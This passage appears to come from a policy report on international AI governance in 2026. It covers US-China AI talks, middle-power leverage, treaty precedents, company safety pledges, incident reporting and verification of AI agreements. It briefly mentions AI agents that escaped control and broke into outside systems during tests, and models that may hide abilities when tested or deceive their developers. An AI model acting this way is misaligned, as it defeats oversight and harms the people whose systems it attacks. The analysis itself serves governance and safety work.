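Some of these countries also have power over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory they need. In theory, these three governments could block supplies to any developer that rejected outside testing. But ASML's machines depend on a light source made by a subsidiary in California, which gives Washington a say over where the machines go, and Taiwan relies on American military support. Blocking supplies would also not affect the chips that developers have already installed. Of the three, only the Netherlands has signed either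 autumn text.

Talent is a weaker source of influence. Google DeepMind is based in London and Bengio in Montreal, but a government cannot stop its researchers from taking jobs in San Francisco.

Middle powers can also give the principle a legitimacy that a superpower could not. A Kenyan minister can repeat a sentence that Finland and Singapore helped launch without seeming to side with Washington or Beijing. That would help spread the wording, but putting pressure on a developer would require refusing a sale or withholding a machine.

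### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

While the middle powers collected signatures, the United States and China were holding talks with each other. Some of what the public knows about these talks comes from official documents, and some only from officials' remarks to reporters, which their governments can more easily disown.

| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials told the press |
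|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Neither side's main summary mentioned AI; China confirmed an AI dialogue on 19 May | Bessent had already described a dialogue |
| Washington, September | Both announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump said that the United States would not slow down or share its lead |
| Shenzhen, November | China published Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Bessent described an understanding on military AI; Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" |

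American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about chip controls. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

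According to Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal reported before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing that the two sides had narrowed the AI agenda to three risks, including loss of control. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers trade boards, beef and 200 Boeing aircraft and does not mention AI. Neither does the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Four days after that briefing, Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

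On 20 September, the day before the September Call, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip controls out of it.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always be under human control.

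The two published accounts of this meeting match on the main points. The White House, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced that the countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese government says only that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue. The White House also announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

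Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, one of the September Call's main demands on companies. A few days later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

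Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump told reporters about "joint guardrails", but the White House did not reply when Frudd asked for more detail (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

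The presidents could have put a promise in writing that day, because they also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported that sources had told the South China Morning Post the three governments were discussing AI in nuclear command and might make commitments on it. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes the declaration as dealing with fuel, the UN, nuclear war and officials' immunity from international courts, and does not include AI among those subjects.

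### A narrow norm of human control

In the same interview, Bessent described the military understanding in three ways. People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The narrowest version would allow a general to approve an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets has been involved. Neither president has to change much to comply. Frudd notes that on 30 September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

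The understanding covers how armies use AI, so it would not have prevented the summer's break-ins. The imagined company with two unexplained escapes could release its model the next day without breaching the understanding. It still matters as a statement of principle. Xi says that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent says that human judgment must stay "firmly in command". Both statements are close to the central sentence of the September Call, although neither government has accepted the duties that come with it.

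The incident channel could do more for safety, because it deals with the kind of accident that has already happened. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick and believable way to explain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the line.

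A hotline also depends on each government having accurate information and answering the other's calls. No federal law requires American developers to report an escape, so the White House might learn of one from the newspapers. In Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary.

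The two governments have meanwhile kept competing. The new chip rule took effect on the day that Trump met Xi. Bessent told CNBC that keeping people in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States must stay ahead. Trump said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", according to CBS News. In November he said that he didn't mind guardrails but that China had none. If he believes this, he is like the player in the assurance game who rushes because he expects the rival to rush. Exchanging test methods could slowly change that belief, but only if each side could see that the other used them.

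Chan thinks Trump is comfortable talking because he is confident of the American lead. If so, the talks are most at risk when a Chinese company catches up, which is also when the two countries would most need them. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI talks with China under Biden, recommends combining narrow talks with maximum pressure, which looks much like Trump's current policy.

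### The land-mine ban

The best precedent for going ahead without the great powers is the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Canada and its allies negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block an agreement. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left the talks when the others refused. Russia and China never joined the treaty.

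The countries that joined the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and about 30 of them have cleared their land of mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey published by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,300 in 2013. The treaty does not explain all of this decline, since several wars ended in those years and donors paid for clearance.

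Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behavior. The United States has hardly used these mines since 1991 and stopped making them in 1997. However, it had restricted exports before the treaty existed, and it sent some mines to Ukraine in 2024. China stopped exporting them and has said that its stockpile is now much smaller. The legal trade in mines almost disappeared. A norm can therefore influence a great power that refuses to sign, at least when following it requires little sacrifice.

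Some countries left the mine treaty when staying in it came to seem too dangerous. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and yearly mine casualties worldwide were above 6,000 again in 2024. Fear of Russia led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Finland have also signed the September Call. Alexander Stubb, who launched the Call with Støre, approved Finland's withdrawal from the mine treaty after 13 years. A country that held back its AI companies while China or the United States raced ahead could come under the same pressure to abandon its commitment.

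AI differs from mines in two ways that make such a ban harder. Mines are cheap weapons that most armies can replace with something else, whereas Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins". Mines also lay in dozens of countries, so each new treaty member could make its own fields safer, whereas most governments have no frontier laboratory to make safe. But AI companies need foreign customers far more than the American army needed foreign approval of its mines, so a coalition of buyers could hurt a developer in a way that the mine treaty's members could never hurt the Pentagon.

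### What the nuclear powers did differently

The United States and the Soviet Union led the push for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They submitted identical drafts in 1967, and about 190 states eventually joined. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty worked partly because both superpowers backed it. Taiwan and South Korea explored building a bomb in the 1970s, but both depended on American protection, and Washington made them stop.

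Even this treaty did not need every critical state at the start, since China and France joined only in 1992. But the two countries with by far the largest arsenals supported it from the beginning. It also required little of them, because on disarmament they promised only to negotiate "in good faith". An AI norm that Washington and Beijing wrote together would probably require just as little of them. They could agree to stop other countries' companies from publishing powerful weights without restricting their own laboratories, which is what many developing countries fear.

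The 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons altogether is a closer match for the September Call. Although 122 governments voted for it and more than 70 have since joined, their support has not made up for the absence of the countries that have nuclear weapons, and no country has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads, about the same share as the United States and China have of the largest AI supercomputers.

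The comparison with nuclear weapons is not exact, because companies sell AI to foreign customers such as hospitals, but do not sell them warheads. The outlook for the middle powers depends mainly on whether they use access to their markets as leverage. If they do not, the United States and China will probably not accept their principle, just as no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

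### What the next year could show

People who think that critical states are indispensable expect more signatures from governments with no frontier developer, and changes at American and Chinese companies only when Trump and Xi agree on something. People who trust the middle powers expect developers to adapt to the conditions their customers set. They also expect Washington and Beijing to start explaining their conduct in the Call's terms, as American officials once did about mines in Korea. Another 20 signatures would fit both predictions, so events in which somebody has to give something up would be better evidence.

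| Event | If critical states are indispensable | If middle powers can lead |
|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Miami, December 2026 | Any words on AI go no further than what Trump and Xi have already said | Supporters of the Manchester Compact start work on a stronger text without them |
| Incident reporting, first half of 2027 | The US–China channel opens, and other governments copy its definition of an incident | The Paris signatories agree on a form first, and American companies use it |
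| A supporter of either autumn text makes outside testing a condition of sale | The developer withdraws its model, or the government gives way | The developer accepts the test and changes the model for all customers |
| Manchester summit, November 2027 | Britain weakens the Compact to keep both powers, or they stay out and their companies ignore it | Members adopt it without one of them, and that country's companies comply anyway |

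The sale condition would be the clearest test, but no government has promised to try it. The bilateral talks will face a test sooner, when the trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses and officials still set up the incident channel, that will show they value it for its own sake. If a renewed tariff dispute stalls the channel, other governments will have good reason not to build their own plans around it.

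## What makes a signed principle change conduct

AI developers will have to carry out most of the next agreement, whether Britain, France or the two leading powers write it. Many developers have already made safety promises to governments, and researchers have checked whether they kept them.

### The record of earlier pledges

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for answers in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024.

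The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure cannot be right, because with 11 zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed 21%.

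The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it, perhaps for good security reasons, scores zero for it. The scoring is generous elsewhere, since companies that make no images or sound automatically passed the questions about labelling them. It is also unclear how much the pledge changed companies' conduct. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but the companies keenest on safety may have behaved much the same without signing.

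The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise that was easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds for severe risk and explaining what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not bring the risk back below a threshold, it would not develop or release the model at all.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 companies that signed in Seoul, four that joined later, and 12 that have published a policy. More than half of the 12 announced theirs in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline probably hurried some of them. But in the month of the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight companies that have not published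 a policy (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

Publishing a framework is also much easier than writing a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 texts against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By these criteria, a framework should link a measure of danger to a measure of protection. For instance, if a model can break into a well-defended company network, its developer should already have shown that thieves cannot steal the model's weights. The median score was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best passage on every point would have scored 54%.

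Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House pledges, 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The same two companies lead on both measures and the same one comes last, but the scores are not comparable. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate public evidence that a company had acted. Stelling and colleagues compared each company's framework with the practices of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Their institute, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

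All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing, which would let safety standards fall across the whole industry.

Stelling and colleagues judged written policies, which a company can ignore. Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. An early draft of the framework set specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4 exceeded them when it came out in July 2025, and xAI left them out of the final framework, published the following month.

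Lawmakers have since given the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach. This may be the most useful result of Seoul, because legislators could require a document that companies had already learned to write. But the fines also give companies a reason to write vaguely, since a breach of "may consider" is hard to prove. Such a law therefore also needs to specify some of the frameworks' contents.

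Companies that join the G7's Hiroshima Process reporting scheme only have to answer a questionnaire. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025 and published the first 20 or so reports that spring. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did many smaller firms, several of them Japanese, that mostly use or adapt other companies' models. No Chinese developer did. The OECD, which runs the scheme, publishes the answers without checking them, and a company loses nothing by staying out. Tanner and colleagues report that governments updated the scheme in May 2026, so it is at least still running.

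### Civil aviation: audits and lost routes

Officials who want something firmer often mention air travel. Guterres mentioned it to the Security Council in September 2025, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote a year later that AI would in time need "similar set-ups".

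Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944, and 193 now belong to it. Its members adopt detailed standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, on subjects from pilots' licences to runway markings. A government that cannot meet a standard has to tell ICAO how its rules differ. Each country licenses its own airlines, and the others accept those licences as long as the requirements for them meet the minimum standards.

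For decades nobody checked systematically whether they did. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. Two years later the United States began to assess whether foreign governments were properly supervising their airlines that flew there. ICAO made its own audits compulsory for all members in 1999. Its auditors examine each government's aviation regulator rather than every aircraft, checking whether the regulator has adequate laws, trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix faults. If they find a grave failing, ICAO publishes a warning.

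ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, and within months Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published a safety warning about Thailand in June, and in December the United States barred Thai carriers from opening new routes there. The Thai government set up a new regulator and made its airlines qualify for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's safety rating until 2025.

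Arnold Barnett of MIT and a co-author estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training explain much of the decline, which began long before ICAO started its audits. Thailand is better evidence of the audits' effect, because its government acted soon after the warning and was under obvious pressure from lost business.

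An AI agreement could copy aviation's practice of auditing the regulator. Foreign officials would not need to examine every American model if they could establish that some American authority could inspect the companies and stop a release. But aviation audits have leverage because a country can refuse to let an aircraft land. A government can block an AI developer's website and forbid hospitals to buy the product, yet it can do little about model weights that its citizens have already downloaded.

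### Nuclear safety: reports and questions

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Støre takes as his model for AI, is best known for inspectors who check whether states are diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The country that runs a reactor is responsible for its safety.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross a border. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed on the first day. Governments did not agree on how to run reactors safely until 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996.

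The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets broad duties, such as having a regulator that is separate from whoever promotes nuclear power. Every three years, each government reports on how it meets these duties, the others send written questions, and officials discuss the answers confidentially at a meeting in Vienna. No inspector follows up, and there is no penalty for a poor report or for staying out. More than 90 parties have joined, including nearly every country with a power reactor, but Iran operated one for years without joining.

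Peer review lets officials learn from one another and gives them an argument to use at home when they ask for money. Japan had taken part from the beginning, but this did not prevent the Fukushima accident in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant's emergency generators and three reactors melted down. Switzerland then proposed a binding rule on preventing long-term contamination, which would have covered old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

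The offer of market access achieved more in Lithuania, which had two Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina. The EU made closing them a condition of membership and helped pay for the closure. Lithuania shut one in 2004 and the other in 2009. Most current AI proposals resemble the convention more than the EU's offer, because they would have governments report to each other but impose no consequences for a poor report.

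The early-notification convention is a more encouraging precedent. Governments that disagreed about reactor design still agreed within months that they wanted to be told about accidents. The trigger for notification is also simple, since a state need not judge an accident's seriousness by its own standards if the radiation may reach a neighbour. Several of the summer's AI break-ins would meet a similar test, because the agents attacked computers outside the developer's own country or could have reached them.

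### The ozone treaty: trade limits and a fund

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning drastically over Antarctica every spring. Many researchers suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were the cause, but they had not yet proved it when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The signatories promised to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

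They also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries that stayed out. A government that refused to join could therefore lose suppliers and customers, and a company could not escape the cuts by moving its factory to a non-member and shipping the gas back. The threat worked against a race to the bottom, because each new member made staying out more expensive for the rest.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still did not join at first, because replacing ozone-depleting chemicals would cost them money and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion.

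All 197 eligible states and the EU have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals on its original lists. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their production every year, and scientists can check these reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan linked much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

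An AI agreement would lack several of these conditions. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, soon had substitutes to sell. A developer that holds back a frontier model has no similar substitute to offer its customers. Foreign laboratories also cannot detect an unauthorised training run from air samples, as they can with CFC emissions.

One part of the design would transfer to AI more easily. The parties can speed up an agreed cut by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds everyone without another round of ratification. A similar rule for AI would reduce the risk of locking in the wrong tests, though Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to let other countries outvote them.

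### Comparing the regimes with AI

| Feature | Civil aviation | Nuclear safety | Ozone | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duty | Detailed standards, with any differences declared | Broad duties, such as a separate regulator | Percentage cuts by fixed dates | Mostly undefined terms, with figures in a few laws |
| Way to check it | Audits of each country's regulator | Written reports and questions | Yearly data and measurements of the air | Tests, usually on terms the developer accepts |
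| Cost of staying out | Lost routes | None | Lost trade | None under either autumn text |
| Help for those who cannot comply | Training and shared inspectors | Advice from other countries | A fund for the extra costs | Some shared expertise; no global fund |
| Disaster that prompted action | Crashes | Chernobyl | The ozone hole | The break-ins of summer 2026 |

Three cases cannot prove which feature matters most, particularly since all three are agreements that survived. The contrast between aviation and nuclear safety suggests that a check changes little unless failing it has consequences. The ozone case suggests that poorer countries will more readily accept a penalty for staying out if others help them join. A disaster seems to prompt governments to negotiate, but it does not determine what they agree to. Chernobyl killed people and contaminated land across borders, yet the nuclear safety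 regime that followed was the weakest of the three.

A pledge can have economic consequences even if it is not a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues recommendations that are not legally binding. Its members examine one another's banking controls and publish a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The Manchester Compact could work the same way, without any parliament ratifying it, if large buyers agreed to treat a bad evaluation as a reason not to buy.

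*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff, also lists the task force among bodies that governments set up quickly when they wanted to. The article criticizes the Security Council's September debate on AI for doing too little with the September Call and for hearing no outside speaker from the Global South or civil society.

### What the Security Council heard

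France convened that debate on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first, followed by company heads Altman, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Stanciuc cites Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack, which lists about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days.

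In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as safe to release. Requiring this before training is the strictest reading of "safety first" and applies it earlier than most of its supporters propose.

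Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful, since an insurer that expects to pay for an accident will want to inspect the company first. But the worst losses may be too large for any insurer. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power, and many responded by capping what operators must pay, which weakens the incentive.

Altman asked for international standards for measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman wants countries to be able to compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman also said that no company should train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems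 for states to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). In June he had gone further on domestic law, arguing that governments should be able to block a dangerous model after compulsory outside testing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

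The American and Chinese replies kept to their governments' known positions. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Kratsios told the Council "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

The proposals are at very different stages.

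| Proposal | What exists | What governments or companies have only promised | What still lacks a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition of incidents | Separate definitions in the EU and some American states | Paris signatories see value in aligning theirs | How to treat an escape that harms nobody |
| Shared reporting | Duties to report to a national or state authority | Faster alerts under the Paris Declaration; a US–China channel | How to warn others without helping attackers |
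| Capability thresholds | Companies' own thresholds; secret American ones for hacking | Work on shared thresholds, promised in Seoul | A measurement that a model cannot fool |
| Evaluation | Testing by government institutes, mostly by agreement | Outside auditors under the White House accord | An agreed pass mark |
| Verification between states | Almost nothing | The September Call's institution, which UN members are to explore | A way to show that a developer has stopped |

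### Incidents and thresholds

Incident reporting is the most advanced measure, and the main difficulty is defining an incident. California's law covers an escaped model only if somebody dies or is injured because of the loss of control, or if the model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception and greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and grew out of a test, so the model's developer could probably have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

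The EU's code of practice has a different list of reportable events and several deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that sells in both places could therefore have to report an event to the EU but not to California.

Aviation officials solved this problem decades ago by separating accidents from "serious incidents", where an accident nearly happened. They also settled who investigates, normally the country where it happened, and who else may take part. Investigators aim to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for pilots to talk. An AI agreement could use the same two categories. The imagined company's two unexplained escapes, which hurt nobody, would then be serious incidents, and other governments would hear of them before the hospitals installed the model.

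The reports also need enough detail to be useful. Delangue called for developers to share the full record of what their agents did, according to Xinhua. An investigator can learn far more from such a record than from a press release, but the record may also show criminals how to repeat the attack. Software security teams handle this by telling the affected company first and publishing the details once it has fixed the flaw. Altman's request for secure channels between governments, operators of vital services and technical experts fits that practice.

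Thresholds are harder. The companies that signed in Seoul set their own, and the two strongest examples scored only about a third in Stelling and colleagues' study. Washington's threshold for a "covered" model depends on classified tests. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration has also refused to publish its security framework for AI, and that organisations on both the left and the right have asked to see it. Other countries cannot adopt or check a threshold they are not allowed to see. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skill could teach hacking, but the level that triggers extra safeguards could be public even if the test questions were not.

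### Can anyone inspect software?

Many experts doubt that states could verify an AI agreement at all. A reactor stays in one place and an aircraft has parts that an engineer can measure, but a model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Its abilities also depend on tools and instructions that people add later, so an inspection might miss what it could do a few days afterwards. A model might also hide an ability when it detects a test. Stelling and colleagues cite this danger as a reason for stricter management than older industries needed.

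Arms control also has a discouraging example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* recalls that governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Biological work is hard to check because thousands of ordinary laboratories use the same equipment for harmless purposes.

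Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can examine the company that makes the software, the buildings in which it runs, and the version that customers receive, without having to read the software itself. Few companies can train a frontier model, and those that can need huge numbers of specialised chips, so the task is closer to inspecting large chemical plants. International inspectors have inspected such plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

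**Developers.** An inspector at a company can read its test records, compare them with its safety framework and interview staff in private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such outside reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them. These reviews would have filled the largest gap in studies of earlier pledges, which could judge only what companies published. Anthropic publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, but a company describing its own conduct has an incentive to report the flattering parts.

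Who pays the reviewer also matters. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to NDTV Profit, so if they also hire the auditors, they will choose both the auditors and many of the standards the auditors apply. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, and the American firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors. An AI agreement could let a government institute approve the reviewers even if developers paid them.

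Suppose two countries agreed to notify each other of any training run above 10^26 computing operations, the South Korean threshold. Thirty thousand chips, each averaging about 4 × 10^14 operations a second (40% of a peak of 10^15), would perform just over 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can see a data centre of that size and its cooling equipment, and chip makers know where they sent their largest orders.

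The calculation also shows how a country could cheat. It could spread the work over several smaller sites, take 300 days with a third of the chips, or use better methods that need fewer operations. A visitor who sees 30,000 busy chips cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Engineers have proposed that each chip keep a tamper-proof log of its work, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declaration, but no government has shown that this works against an owner who wants to deceive inspectors.

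Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. This is the penalty problem in the race between two countries, because neither can punish rushing that it cannot see. Present methods might reveal a new training run on the largest scale, but they would probably miss researchers who kept improving an existing model with a few thousand chips.

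**Releases.** Officials can at least check that customers receive the model that the evaluators tested. An evaluator can compute the model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. An inspector with access to the company's servers can later compute the fingerprint of the model there and compare the two. Anyone can do the same with published weights.

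A matching fingerprint does not show that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Similarly, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. American researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models after release, partly through customers' reports of problems, and compare the results with the developer's tests.

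Most of this depends on admitting foreign inspectors, which neither the United States nor China has offered to do. Incident reports, fingerprints and tests that a buyer runs on the finished product need the least cooperation from the two countries. A group of governments could require all three in the contracts under which their hospitals and ministries buy AI, without waiting for a treaty.
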